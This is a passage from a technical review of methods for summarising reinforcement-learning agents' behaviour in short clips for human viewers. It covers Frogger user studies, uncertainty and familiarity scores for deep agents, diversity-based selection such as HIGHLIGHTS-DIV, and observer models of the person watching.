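| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
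| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The large scores may exaggerate viewers' errors, because a softmax at a low temperature turns small differences in ratings into near certainty. Suppose the correct ratings of three agents are 4, 3.5 and 2, and viewers rate them 3.5, 4 and 2. The divergence is 0.04 at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 at 0.1. A score near 1 is good evidence that viewers put two agents in the wrong order, but not that they were badly wrong about either. The scores also come without margins of error, and everyone who saw a given type appears to have watched the same videos, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

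Viewers of the frequent clips ranked the agents' levels almost perfectly but misjudged which ones needed help, mainly because of their answers about the high-vision and fear-water agents. Viewers of the infrequent clips judged the need for help well but the levels very badly, because of their answers about the optimised and high-vision agents. Some of this is probably due to where the rare moments occurred. The high-vision agent's least frequent states were on logs near the left edge of the river, so its clips showed it past the road, where it usually ran out of moves. Viewers of these clips were also wrong about where it spent its time.

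With two clips of each kind, the divergence fell to 0.06 on both questions, although the summary had the same number of clips as before. Frequent clips showed viewers normal play, and infrequent ones showed them situations in which an agent might fail. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude more generally that viewers who see only good moments or only bad ones form wrong expectations, and that a summary should include both. Frequent and infrequent clips together were also the best of the eleven types for judging where each agent needed practice, with an average divergence of 0.16 over the three agents.

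The evidence for mixing extremes is strongest for frequency, because mixing gave less consistent results on the other dimensions. Combining maxima and minima was better than minima alone on both questions and better than maxima alone on levels. But combining certain and uncertain clips gave a divergence of 0.23 on levels, worse than certain clips alone (0.09) or uncertain clips alone (0.04). Certain clips alone did about as well overall as any mixture. Four clips of an agent doing what it had thoroughly learned seem to have been enough to rank these three agents, perhaps because the agents had learned such different things. The optimised agent had 33 states that passed the threshold for certainty, the high-vision agent had 10 and the fear-water agent had 2.

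### Why one clip of everything did badly

The summary with one clip of each element was 50% longer than the four-clip summaries, but it was worse than most of them at showing viewers how the agents compared. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that so many different kinds of moment confused viewers, and that viewers underestimated the agents because half the clips showed them in difficulty.

The viewers also didn't know why each clip was in the summary. With one clip of each kind, only one in six was chosen because it showed common behaviour, and nothing marked it as typical. In a summary with two clips of frequent behaviour and two of infrequent behaviour, half the footage is typical, and even a viewer who doesn't know how the clips were chosen has a fair chance of noticing that two look routine. Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding short descriptions of what each highlight conveys, along with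 figures for the agent's overall performance.

The six-clip summary did better than most of the others on the question of where each agent spent its time, with divergences of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.18 for the three agents. Variety seems to have helped people see where the agents went, even though it gave them a poor idea of how good the agents were.

A single sequence worked surprisingly well, with divergences of 0.12 and 0.02. Viewers were most confident after watching it and least confident after the summary with one clip of each element. In Frogger, a sequence shows almost the whole task, so a viewer can see whether and how the frog gets across. This advantage may not carry over to tasks with many separate goals or thousands of steps. The robot's manager, for example, would see one complete trip from a low point to a delivery but learn nothing about the other places in the building.

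### The agent that feared water

Sequeira and Gervasio also compared each agent's ratings with its own results separately. All eleven summaries of the fear-water agent scored 0.98 or 0.99 on both questions, where 1 is the worst possible score. They attribute this to the agent's behaviour being so limited that no element could identify anything distinctive in it. Consistent with this, the type of summary had a much smaller effect on this agent's ratings than on those of the other agents (effect size 0.07, against 0.32 to 0.40).

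But the way they measured the error accounts for most of these scores. They rescaled the ratings and the results to run from 0 to 1, treated each as a bell curve, and calculated the Hellinger distance, which depends on the widths of the two curves as well as their centres. The fear-water agent reached level 1 in every game and lost three lives in every game, so its true results have no spread at all, and the bell curve for them is a spike. The ratings of some forty people always have some spread. When two bell curves have the same centre but widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the Hellinger distance is

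$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}}.$$

If one curve is a thousand times wider than the other, this gives 0.98. Viewers whose average rating was exactly right would therefore have scored as badly as viewers who were completely wrong, so no summary could have done well.

The comparison between agents is more informative. In that comparison, the fear-water agent caused large errors only with minima, on both questions, and with frequent clips, on the need for help. Seven of the eleven types had a divergence of 0.06 or less on the need for help, so viewers generally noticed that this agent needed more help than the others.

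The summaries didn't convey what kind of help the fear-water agent needed. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers thought it needed equal practice everywhere, but its real difficulty was jumping onto logs. Clips don't show this plainly, because an agent that avoids the river looks much like one that hasn't reached it yet. The scores for this question are also hard to interpret, because Sequeira and Gervasio took the number of deaths in each region as the correct answer. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly said that it needed practice there would have counted as wrong.

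One element they left out of the experiment did identify the problem. Their framework can compare an agent's local maxima with its designer's list of goals and report any that aren't on the list. In Frogger, the list contained only states with a lily pad directly ahead. The optimised and high-vision agents had no unexpected goals, but all three of the fear-water agent's maxima were unexpected. The state it valued most had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen on its left. This check depends on someone knowing what the goals should be, which is easy in Frogger and for a robot that delivers parcels. Average prediction error, which doesn't require such a list, would have been misleading. The fear-water agent's error was by far the lowest of the three, at 30 against 196 and 270, because it had seen so little of the game.

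### The missing comparison

Sequeira and Gervasio took the idea of short clips from the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, but none of their eleven types chose clips by the best–worst gap or at random. Their experiment compares interestingness elements only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether clips of frequent and infrequent situations would help a viewer more than clips chosen by the gap. The delivery robot example gives some reason to use both the gap and visit counts, since the gap finds the stair edge and visit counts find the dead battery.

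The gap is still a common standard of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its study with viewers. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a version of the framework for agents that use neural networks, added the gap as a new dimension called riskiness.

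## Uncertainty, unfamiliarity and surprise in deep agents

Visit counts identify the robot's unfamiliar room only because the robot has just six states. A deep agent uses a neural network to turn raw input, such as camera images, into actions. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the count of a state is almost always zero for such an agent. An ordinary stretch of corridor in slightly different light and a room full of smoke would both have a count of zero.

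### What replaces the visit count

Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which gives a new state credit for its similarity to earlier ones. They start from a density model, a program that learns from the states seen so far how probable each state is. Suppose the model gives state $s$ the probability $\rho(s)$, and the probability $\rho'(s)$ after seeing $s$ once more. If the model were simply counting, with $N$ visits to $s$ out of $n$ in total, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving the two equations for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

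$$\hat{N}(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,(1-\rho'(s))}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}.$$

If one more visit raises the probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, even if the agent has never received that exact image before. If it raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 0.1, so the state is nearly new.

They tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero when the chicken first got there, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong. These errors matter little for a summary that shows the rarest states, because choosing those states only requires ranking them correctly.

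The method in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) relies on three conditions. A state's probability must rise when the model trains on it, the model must train on each state exactly once, as the agent meets it, and the model's learning steps must shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Someone who has only a finished agent and some recordings therefore can't expect sensible pseudo-counts from a density model trained in the usual way, with many passes over the data.

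Random network distillation avoids probabilities altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network with random weights that never change, and train a second network to reproduce its output on the states the agent meets. The unfamiliarity score is the remaining error:

$$u(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat{f}$ the trained one. The error tends to be small for states like those in the training data and large for others. In a check with images of handwritten digits, they trained the second network mostly on zeros and partly on another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data rose.

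They also plotted the score over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer passes through rooms full of traps. Many of its peaks came when the explorer lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. The largest came when the explorer first handled a torch. Viewers would probably want to see these moments, but the plot covers only one game from the middle of training. By the end of training, the second network may have been trained on so many narrow escapes that they no longer cause peaks.

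The score is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that it is a distance with no fixed scale, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the network learns. According to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), small choices in setting up the fixed network and the training can substantially change the quality of a value function built on such errors. A ranking of one agent's states may still be useful, but a threshold taken from another agent probably won't be.

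### Four meanings of uncertainty

Researchers use "uncertainty" to mean several things, including unfamiliarity. The table lists four of them, each with a moment from the robot's behaviour when that kind is high and the others are low or unremarkable.

| What is uncertain | Usual estimator | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Which action the agent will take | Policy entropy | Dead battery |
| What the environment will do | Spread of a learned distribution of returns or next states | On the way to an office whose occupant is out half the time |
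| What the agent has had too little data to learn | Disagreement among separately trained networks | Unfamiliar room |
| Whether the latest prediction was right | Error in the predicted value or next state | Ladder behind the narrow door |

The dead-battery state has the highest normalised entropy of the robot's six states, but the robot has almost nothing left to learn there because none of its actions has any effect.

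Suppose a delivery is worth 20 if the office's occupant is in and 0 if not, and the two are equally likely. All the way there, the expected return is 10 with a standard deviation of 10 (ignoring the discount). The robot has made the trip thousands of times, always goes the same way, and finds each step along the corridor just as it predicted. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, call the remaining uncertainty about the return aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness that more experience can't remove. An agent can learn to estimate it by predicting the distribution of returns instead of just the average.

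Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would reduce. The usual way to measure it is to train $K$ networks separately and see how far their predictions $\mu_k$ differ from their average $\bar{\mu}$:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar{\mu}(s,a)\right)^2.$$

In the unfamiliar room, five networks might value going forward at 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11. The robot uses their average, 6, as its estimate, and their variance is 13.6. In the corridor they might give 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1, with a variance of 0.004. The higher variance is a warning that the estimate for the room is less reliable, which neither the best–worst gap nor the entropy provides. Training at a lower temperature would reduce the entropy without teaching the robot anything about the room.

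Surprise is a prediction that turns out wrong. The temporal-difference error compares the value of a state with what the next step reveals:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The prediction error at the narrow door is normally close to zero. One night a workman leaves a ladder just behind the door. The robot hits it and receives a penalty of 20, so the error is -20. Beforehand the policy was almost certain, the outcome had always been the same, and the five networks would have agreed, because they had all learned from a door without a ladder. Disagreement therefore does not reveal mistakes that all the networks share, and prediction error reveals them only if they happen in the recording.

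### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

These estimators overlap more in practice than they do in the table. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) mainly warns that the spread of a learned return distribution measures randomness well only where the agent has plenty of data. Elsewhere, the distribution may be wide because the network has not yet learned its shape, so a summary of "risky" states would include many unfamiliar ones.

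They separate the two with a pair of networks, $A$ and $B$. Each predicts a set of quantiles $y_i$, values that divide the possible returns into equally likely ranges. The estimates are

$$\tilde{\sigma}^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\right], \qquad \tilde{\sigma}^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{cov}_i(y_i^A, y_i^B).$$

Suppose $A$ predicts 2, 6 and 10 and $B$ predicts 6, 6 and 6. From $A$ alone, the outcome would appear random, with a variance of 10.7. The covariance between the two networks' predictions is zero because $B$'s predictions don't vary, and the epistemic estimate is 5.3. An estimate from two networks is rough, but here it attributes all the uncertainty to lack of data.

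Clements and colleagues tested the difference on a small grid with a cliff. A path along the edge earned 4.8 on average, with a 5% chance that the wind blew the agent off, and a safe path always earned 4. Two agents that avoided random outcomes learned the safe path, but the one that measured randomness by the spread of a single network's quantiles took longer to find it and fell more often.

Errors in predicting the next state combine even more causes. Burda and colleagues list four: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. The standard example of randomness is a television showing static. A robot that passes one in the lobby will mispredict the next image every time, however well it knows the lobby, so choosing clips by this error would give the manager footage of the television. Random network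 distillation avoids this problem because the output it has to predict is a fixed function of the current image, so chance doesn't add to the error.

Ensembles also avoid this problem if the networks agree about the average outcome. But Charpentier and colleagues point out that a finite number of networks is not guaranteed to give a meaningful score on extreme inputs. Randomly switching off parts of one network and comparing the resulting predictions takes less computation but has the same weakness, and its uncertainty does not necessarily shrink as data accumulates. Charpentier and colleagues propose two checks that anyone could run before using such a score to pick clips: the score should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and it should be higher in environments very different from that one.

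### Seven scores for deep agents

*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) rebuilt the interestingness framework for agents with neural networks. It replaced the visit counts with numbers read from the networks at each step. It used five scores, which IxDRL (Sequeira and Gervasio) extended to seven. Each score is meant to lie between -1 and 1.

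| Dimension | Formula at step $t$ | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $2V_{[0,1]}(s_t) - 1$ | Situations near to or far from the agent's goals |
| Confidence | $1 - 2\bar{H}(s_t)$ | Certain and uncertain choices of action |
| Goal conduciveness | $\sin(\arctan(\rho\,\frac{d}{dt}V_{[0,1]}(s_t)))$ | Rapid progress or rapid loss |
| Incongruity | $r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$, divided by the range of rewards | Unexpected outcomes |
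| Riskiness | $2(\max_{a_1}\pi(a_1 \mid s_t) - \max_{a_2 \neq a_1}\pi(a_2 \mid s_t)) - 1$ | States where a wrong action is costly |
| Stochasticity | $\frac{1}{\lvert A\rvert}\sum_a \left(1 - 4\lvert D(Q(\cdot \mid s_t,a)) - 0.5\rvert\right)$ | Random outcomes |
| Familiarity | $1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d(s^i_{t+1}, s^j_{t+1})$ | Well-explored and poorly explored situations |

$V_{[0,1]}$ is the state value rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over all recorded steps, and $\bar{H}$ is the normalised entropy, which is replaced by another measure of spread for continuous actions. The program estimates the slope of the value from recent steps. The constant $\rho$ is 100, so a steady fall of 0.01 per step gives a goal conduciveness of -0.71. $D$ measures the dispersion of the learned return distribution, from 0 when all the probability is on one value to 1 when it is split between the two ends of the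 range. In the formula for familiarity, $K$ models each predict the next state from the current state and action, and $d$ is the distance between two predictions.

Three of the formulas don't quite measure what their names suggest. For agents that learn action values, Sequeira and Gervasio recommend measuring riskiness as the gap between the best and worst values, but in their experiments they used the difference between the two highest action probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this gives the robot a riskiness of almost 1 at the narrow door and -0.93 at the stair edge, because three safe actions at the stair edge share the probability. The formula doesn't use the least likely action, which is the one that leads to the fall.

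Stochasticity is highest when $D$ is 0.5 and lowest when $D$ is 0 or 1. A coin toss between the best and the worst return the network can represent would therefore score -1, the same as a certain outcome. Familiarity is measured only for the action the agent took. In the unfamiliar room the robot goes forward, so the score could show that the models' predictions differ about going forward, but not that the models have learned nothing about going back, the action that leads to disaster.

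### What the scores revealed about three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately trained the agents less well than they could have, so that the agents would have weaknesses to find, and recorded 1,000 runs of each agent.

| Task | Results | Scores available |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall | Average reward 110, standard deviation 143 | All except familiarity |
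| Hopper: make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward | Average reward 3,415, standard deviation 105 | All seven |
| A StarCraft II battle: destroy an enemy command centre | Succeeded in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25%, ran out of time in 39% | All except stochasticity and familiarity |

Familiarity could be measured only in Hopper, because that agent learned several models of its environment. The average was close to 1, as expected in the environment where the agent had trained. The agent was not tested in an unfamiliar environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would fall there. The result for confidence was clearer. Confidence rose as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. The critical-state approach predicts this pattern.

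For Breakout, Sequeira and Gervasio grouped the runs by their average scores alone. In two of the five groups, one of 70 runs and one of 63, all the runs had the same length and game score, so each group is probably one sequence of play repeated, which any method would have grouped together. The group of 70 also had the highest stochasticity. In those runs the ball bounced about above the wall, and they suggest that the agent received different rewards in what looked to it like the same situation. If all 70 runs were identical, the high stochasticity came from something the agent couldn't predict, and the game itself need not have been random.

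The StarCraft agent, which both papers analyse, had learned to use some of its units much better than others. It was confident with Banshees, aircraft that the command centre's defenders couldn't shoot down, but not with siege tanks, and it tended to wander around after capturing the tanks. A manager who saw only the 36% success rate would miss this difference.

In the same analysis, some of the scores added little. Sequeira and colleagues sorted the StarCraft runs into seven groups, and each group's average riskiness was within 0.13 of its average confidence. Incongruity averaged between -0.01 and 0.01 in every group. Positive and negative surprises cancel in an average, so finding surprising moments requires looking at single steps. In this task, large incongruity values came when the agent received Banshees or the enemy received reinforcements.

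To find single moments, both papers use a standard outlier test to pick out steps where a score is unusually far from its average. At one such step, confidence about the Banshees dropped suddenly, and the recording showed them turning away from the command centre to help the ground units. A separate model, trained to predict confidence from features of the battle, pointed to the same events. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that a person could respond by keeping the ground units out of the fight or by retraining the agent. Because the outlier test compares each score with the agent's usual behaviour, an agent that was unsure all the time would have few outliers, although it would need help more.

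### Use with people and in choosing tests

Neither paper showed its results to viewers. Both describe the experiments as a necessary first step, and IxDRL is aimed at agent designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. Viewers have judged summaries built from low-entropy states and from the older count-based scores. Nobody seems to have tested whether clips chosen by ensemble disagreement, the spread of returns or prediction error help people more than random clips.

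Recent work on these tools is mostly about training or testing agents. The closest to choosing episodes for review is *DreamTest* (2026), which proposes searching for test cases in world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment responds, instead of in the real environment. Such a search could in principle reach situations that no recording contains, such as the robot going back in the unfamiliar room. But if a world model were trained on the robot's own experience, very little of its training data would come from that room, so its predictions there would need checking in the building itself.

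## Diversity among the chosen states

All the scores so far, from the gaps to ensemble disagreement, rate one state at a time, so a program that takes the highest scores can fill a summary with near copies of one scene. Suppose the manager now has time for five clips, and the building has five staircases. The drops differ slightly, so the robot's best–worst gaps at the five edges are 60, 59, 58, 57 and 56. The next highest state, the junction, scores 10. All five clips then show the robot stopping short of some stairs, and the manager learns very little from the last four.

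This happens easily because similar states tend to have similar action values, so states that resemble a top-ranked one probably rank near the top too. The 50-step wait between picks in HIGHLIGHTS doesn't prevent it, because the robot can go back to the stairs after the wait.

### Comparing a state with its closest match

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that Amir and Amir built to deal with this, changes one comparison in the original algorithm. When the summary is full and a new state $s$ arrives:

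1. The program computes the best–worst gap $I(s)$ as before.
2. It finds the state $s'$ in the summary that is most similar to $s$.
3. If $I(s) > I(s')$, the clip of $s$ replaces the clip of $s'$. Otherwise the program discards $s$.

A state of modest importance can stay in the summary because the algorithm compares it only with similar states. Amir and Amir describe only this comparison, so the example below assumes that a summary with room left accepts any state, as in the original algorithm.

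The program needs a way to measure similarity. For the robot, take the width of the open floor around it: 1 metre at the narrow door, 2 in the corridor, 3.5 at the stair edge and 5 at the junction. Two states are similar if their widths are close. With a budget of two clips, the stream that left the original algorithm with two clips of the stairs now goes as follows. (The program still ignores the stair edge at steps 30 and 140 because it is waiting.)

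| Step | State | Gap | Most similar state in the summary | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor | 0.3 | None, a place is free | Corridor |
| 51 | Corridor | 0.3 | Not needed, a place is free | Corridor, corridor |
| 120 | Junction | 10 | Corridor | Junction, corridor |
| 200 | Narrow door | 8 | Corridor | Junction, door |
| 260 | Stair edge | 60 | Junction | Stair edge, door |
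| 400 | Stair edge | 60 | Stair edge | Stair edge, door |

The manager now sees the stairs and the door. But the result depends on the order in which the robot meets the states. If it starts its shift at one staircase and has reached another by step 51, the two stair edges fill both places in the summary. Every later state has a stair edge as its closest match and fails to replace it, so the final summary shows two clips of stairs, which the rule was meant to prevent. If the robot meets the stairs first, the junction at step 51 and the door later, the final summary shows the stairs and the junction.

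Longer runs make the first of these outcomes less likely. With Amir and Amir's settings, the five places fill by step 201 of the first of 50 games, probably with some routine states that almost any later state can displace. The rule also sets no minimum similarity, so at step 260 the junction lost its place as the closest match to the stair edge, although the two have little in common.

Huber and colleagues avoided both problems by working from a recording of 10,000 states. Their program sorts the states by importance, then goes down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already chosen or to the states shown around that one. When the robot's states are ranked by the best–worst gap, this method picks the stairs and the junction regardless of the order of events.

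The method needs a numerical limit for "too similar". Huber and colleagues measured the similarity of every pair among 1,000 randomly chosen states and counted the most similar 3% of pairs as too similar, because they saw no obvious duplicates in a sample at that level. The limit therefore depends on how the agent spends its time. Most random pairs of moments from the robot's day come from the corridor, so the closest 3% would all be almost identical corridor scenes. Two stair edges that differed slightly more than those scenes would both be allowed.

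### The second experiment with viewers

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on 48 new participants, who compared the same three Pac-Man agents using diverse clips, ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clips and random clips. Diversity helped with the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 training games, whose average scores were only 470 points apart. The odds of choosing the better agent were 4.2 times as high with the diverse clips as with the ordinary ones ($p = 0.007$). The other two pairs showed no significant difference. (Huber and colleagues' text places the gain in the comparison of the medium and strongest agents, but the caption of their own chart agrees with the original.)

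Over all three pairs, the odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. If people had been right half the time with random clips, they would have been right 75% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 84% with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Most of the improvement over random clips therefore came from choosing important states, and the rest from diversity.

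The advantage of the diverse clips may be overstated, because people did worse on the hardest pair with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clips than participants in the first experiment had. Amir and Amir reply that inattention should have lowered scores with both kinds of clip, since everyone saw both. The difference between the two kinds also remained significant when they added the HIGHLIGHTS answers from the first experiment.

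The explanations that viewers gave are a second reason. For the hardest pair, viewers often mentioned that the weaker agent's diverse summary showed a ghost eating Pac-Man, or that the stronger agent's summary showed it eating ghosts. Ghosts can catch the stronger agent too, and a clip of that would have pointed viewers towards the wrong answer. As in the first experiment, three agents are too few to show how often a diverse summary happens to include the revealing moment.

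Diversity had less consistent effects on confidence and preference. Participants were more confident with diverse clips than with ordinary ones on both the hardest and the easiest pairs. They were also more accurate on the hardest pair, but not significantly more accurate on the easiest. They tended to prefer the diverse summary of the medium agent, but not significantly ($p = 0.1$), and had no preference between summaries of the strongest agent.

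### One state from each group

Huang and colleagues also found that critical states may be very similar to each other. Their remedy sorts the states into groups before choosing any:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 steps and compute how critical each state is.
2. Keep the most critical 10%, which is 1,000 states.
3. Describe each of these by the output of the neural network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its final answer.
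4. Divide them into ten clusters with k-means++, an algorithm that starts from ten well-separated centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats.
5. Show the most critical state of each cluster.

Clustering considers all the states together, so the order in which they arrived doesn't matter, although the random choice of starting centres can.

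Clustering can restore variety only among the states that pass the 10% cut. In 1,000 steps, the robot's 100 most critical states by the best–mean gap are its 30 visits to the stair edge, its 60 visits to the door and ten of its 100 visits to the junction. Three clusters could give the manager one clip of each place, but ten clusters would give at least seven repeats. If the robot were at the stair edge for 100 steps in every 1,000, only stair edges would pass the cut, and all ten clusters would show them.

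Clustering also doesn't guarantee that the chosen states differ much. The most critical state in one cluster may lie at its border, beside the most critical state in a neighbouring cluster. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their ten states with the ten most critical states chosen without clustering, so we can't tell from their study how much the clustering contributed.

### Keeping the clips far apart

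The rule in Sequeira and Gervasio's framework scores a whole set of clips by how far apart its members are. Once the summary has its full number of clips, $k$, a new candidate brings the total to $k+1$. The program then tries leaving out each one in turn and keeps the $k$ states with the highest value of

$$\max_{i \neq j} d(s_i, s_j) \times \min_{i \neq j} d(s_i, s_j),$$

where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards a set that spans a wide range, and the second penalises a set in which any two members are close.

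Suppose the robot's summary has room for three states and already holds the door, the corridor and the stair edge when the junction comes up as a candidate. Dividing the differences in width by 4 puts them between 0 and 1.

| State left out | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Narrow door | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| Stair edge | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
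| Junction | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The program drops the corridor, as the manager would want, but only by luck, because the product doesn't depend on how much a state matters. If the floor at the stair edge were 1.5 metres wide instead of 3.5, the program would drop the stairs and keep the corridor.

Using the smallest distance keeps out copies. Using the average distance between pairs, a more obvious measure, does not. Two clips of the door and two of the junction have an average distance of 0.67, while one clip each of the door, corridor, stair edge and junction average 0.56. The average is therefore higher for the set with copies, whereas the product gives that set a score of zero. But the product fails if the candidates contain several copies. If three clips must be chosen from four candidates that form two identical pairs, every possible set scores zero and the program has no basis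 for choosing.

Researchers who select training data for agents use a score that combines the distances between all pairs of runs. They put the similarity of each pair, from 0 to 1, in a square table and take its determinant, which is zero if any two runs are identical. For two runs with similarity $q$, it is $1 - q^2$. *PGDG* (2026) uses this score to pick varied practice runs for two-armed robots, and *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) considers both the determinant and the average distance for language-model agents. Both papers are about improving training, so they offer no evidence about what helps a viewer.

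Every Frogger summary with more than one clip used the product rule, so that experiment doesn't show what the rule added either.

### What counts as similar

All these methods need a measure of distance between states, and Amir and Amir assume that somebody can supply one. They suggest the Euclidean (straight-line) distance for states described by lists of numbers. This can go wrong even for a simple robot whose state consists of the floor width in metres and the battery charge in per cent. Suppose the robot is at the stair edge with 90% charge after delivering two parcels, at the narrow door with 89% soon afterwards, and at the stair edge again with 40% after its thirtieth parcel. The Euclidean distance between the two visits to the stair edge is larger than the distance between the first visit and the door, because the battery charge changes by far more than the floor width.

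| Distance based on | The two stair edges | The first stair edge and the door |
|---|---|---|
| Width and charge as recorded | 50 | 2.7 |
| Width and charge, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Number of parcels delivered | 28 | 0 |

Measured with the recorded numbers, the two stair edges are the most different pair, so a program that selects for variety would show both. Rescaling the numbers makes the door stand out instead. *PGDG* rescales positions and orientations to comparable ranges before it measures distance.

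Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score as their distance because they wanted clips from different stages of the game. The robot's equivalent of a score is the number of parcels delivered. This distance does select clips from different stages, but it treats a frog on the road and a frog on the river as identical if the score is the same, and two identical road crossings as different if the player has scored in between.

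Huber and colleagues measured the distance between states on the agents' raw input, four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. This measure depends on where things are on the screen, so two narrow escapes in opposite corners of the maze may count as very different, even though a viewer would learn the same thing from both. Two states that differ only in whether Pac-Man can eat a nearby ghost may count as almost the same, though the agent should flee the ghost in one and chase it in the other.

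The hidden-layer features that Huang and colleagues used better reflect what states mean, because the network has learned to represent states in a way that helps it choose actions. States that call for the same response tend to end up close together. But when the agent fails to distinguish two states, the summary tends to miss the difference too. If a car's network represents an empty crossing and an occupied one in nearly the same way, both will probably fall into one cluster, and the viewer will see only one of them and miss a mistake they need to know about. Features from a separate network, or a list of situations that a person has written, would not have this problem.

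A distance between states also leaves out what happens next. Suppose the robot stops safely at the stair edge on 29 visits and slips on a wet floor on the thirtieth. The gap is 60 every time, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps the clip it already has and rejects the slip as a duplicate. Amir and Amir suggest measuring diversity over complete trajectories, which would distinguish the slip from the safe stops. Methods that use a model of the person watching need no such distance, since they can estimate how much another clip would change what that person expects.

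### The loss of proportion

Removing copies also hides how common each kind of state is. A diverse summary with one clip each of the corridor, the junction, the door, the stair edge and the unfamiliar room gives them equal time, although the robot is in the corridor 200 times as often as in the unfamiliar room. Five random clips would give the manager a better idea of an ordinary night. Ranking by importance already has this drawback, and selecting for diversity adds to it.

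Showing similar clips can also help people recognise a habit. If the robot scrapes the frame at five different doors, people who see only one of those clips may think it was an accident.

Telling viewers how likely each state is, as Amir and Amir advise, would restore much of the information that diversity removes, and the methods could supply these figures with little extra computation. Clustering already counts the states in each clip's cluster. However, these counts cover only the states that survived the first cut, so the robot's junction would get a count of 10 when the true figure is 100. To correct this, a program should assign every state in the full recording to its nearest cluster before showing a count beside the clip. None of the three studies showed viewers such figures.

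## Choosing states with a model of the person watching

Measuring the distance between states is an indirect way to estimate whether viewers would learn anything from one more clip. Some researchers estimate this directly, by looking for examples that would let a person work out the rest of the agent's behaviour rather than for states that matter to the agent. The summary can then include a state where the choice of action hardly matters, if viewers would otherwise guess wrongly about what the agent does in many similar states.

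Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\left(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\ \pi\right) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k.$$

$T$ is a set of $k$ examples, each a state with the action the agent takes there. $M$ is the observer model, and $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy it predicts after processing the examples. The function $\rho$ measures how well the prediction matches the agent's real policy $\pi$, for instance as the share of unseen states where the predicted action is correct. Choosing $T$ this way is a case of machine teaching, the reverse of machine learning. The teacher already knows the answer and looks for the smallest or best set of examples that leads a learner with a fixed method to it.

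The formula contains no importance score, so everything depends on $M$.

### Inferring goals and copying actions

Researchers have mostly used two observer models. In one, the person infers the agent's goal and predicts its actions by planning towards the same goal. Its computational version is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. In the other, the person ignores goals and expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. Its computational version is imitation learning. Lage and colleagues cite psychological research in support of both models. People often explain what others do by their beliefs and desires, and they also classify new things by their similarity to things they remember.

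The two models can lead to different examples even in a grid of six cells. The grid below is adapted from one in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018). An agent moves one cell at a time towards the goal. It receives a reward of −1 for entering a white cell or the goal, and −5 for entering the grey cell. The table shows the agent's best move from each cell.

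| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Goal | Grey cell: go left | White cell: go down |
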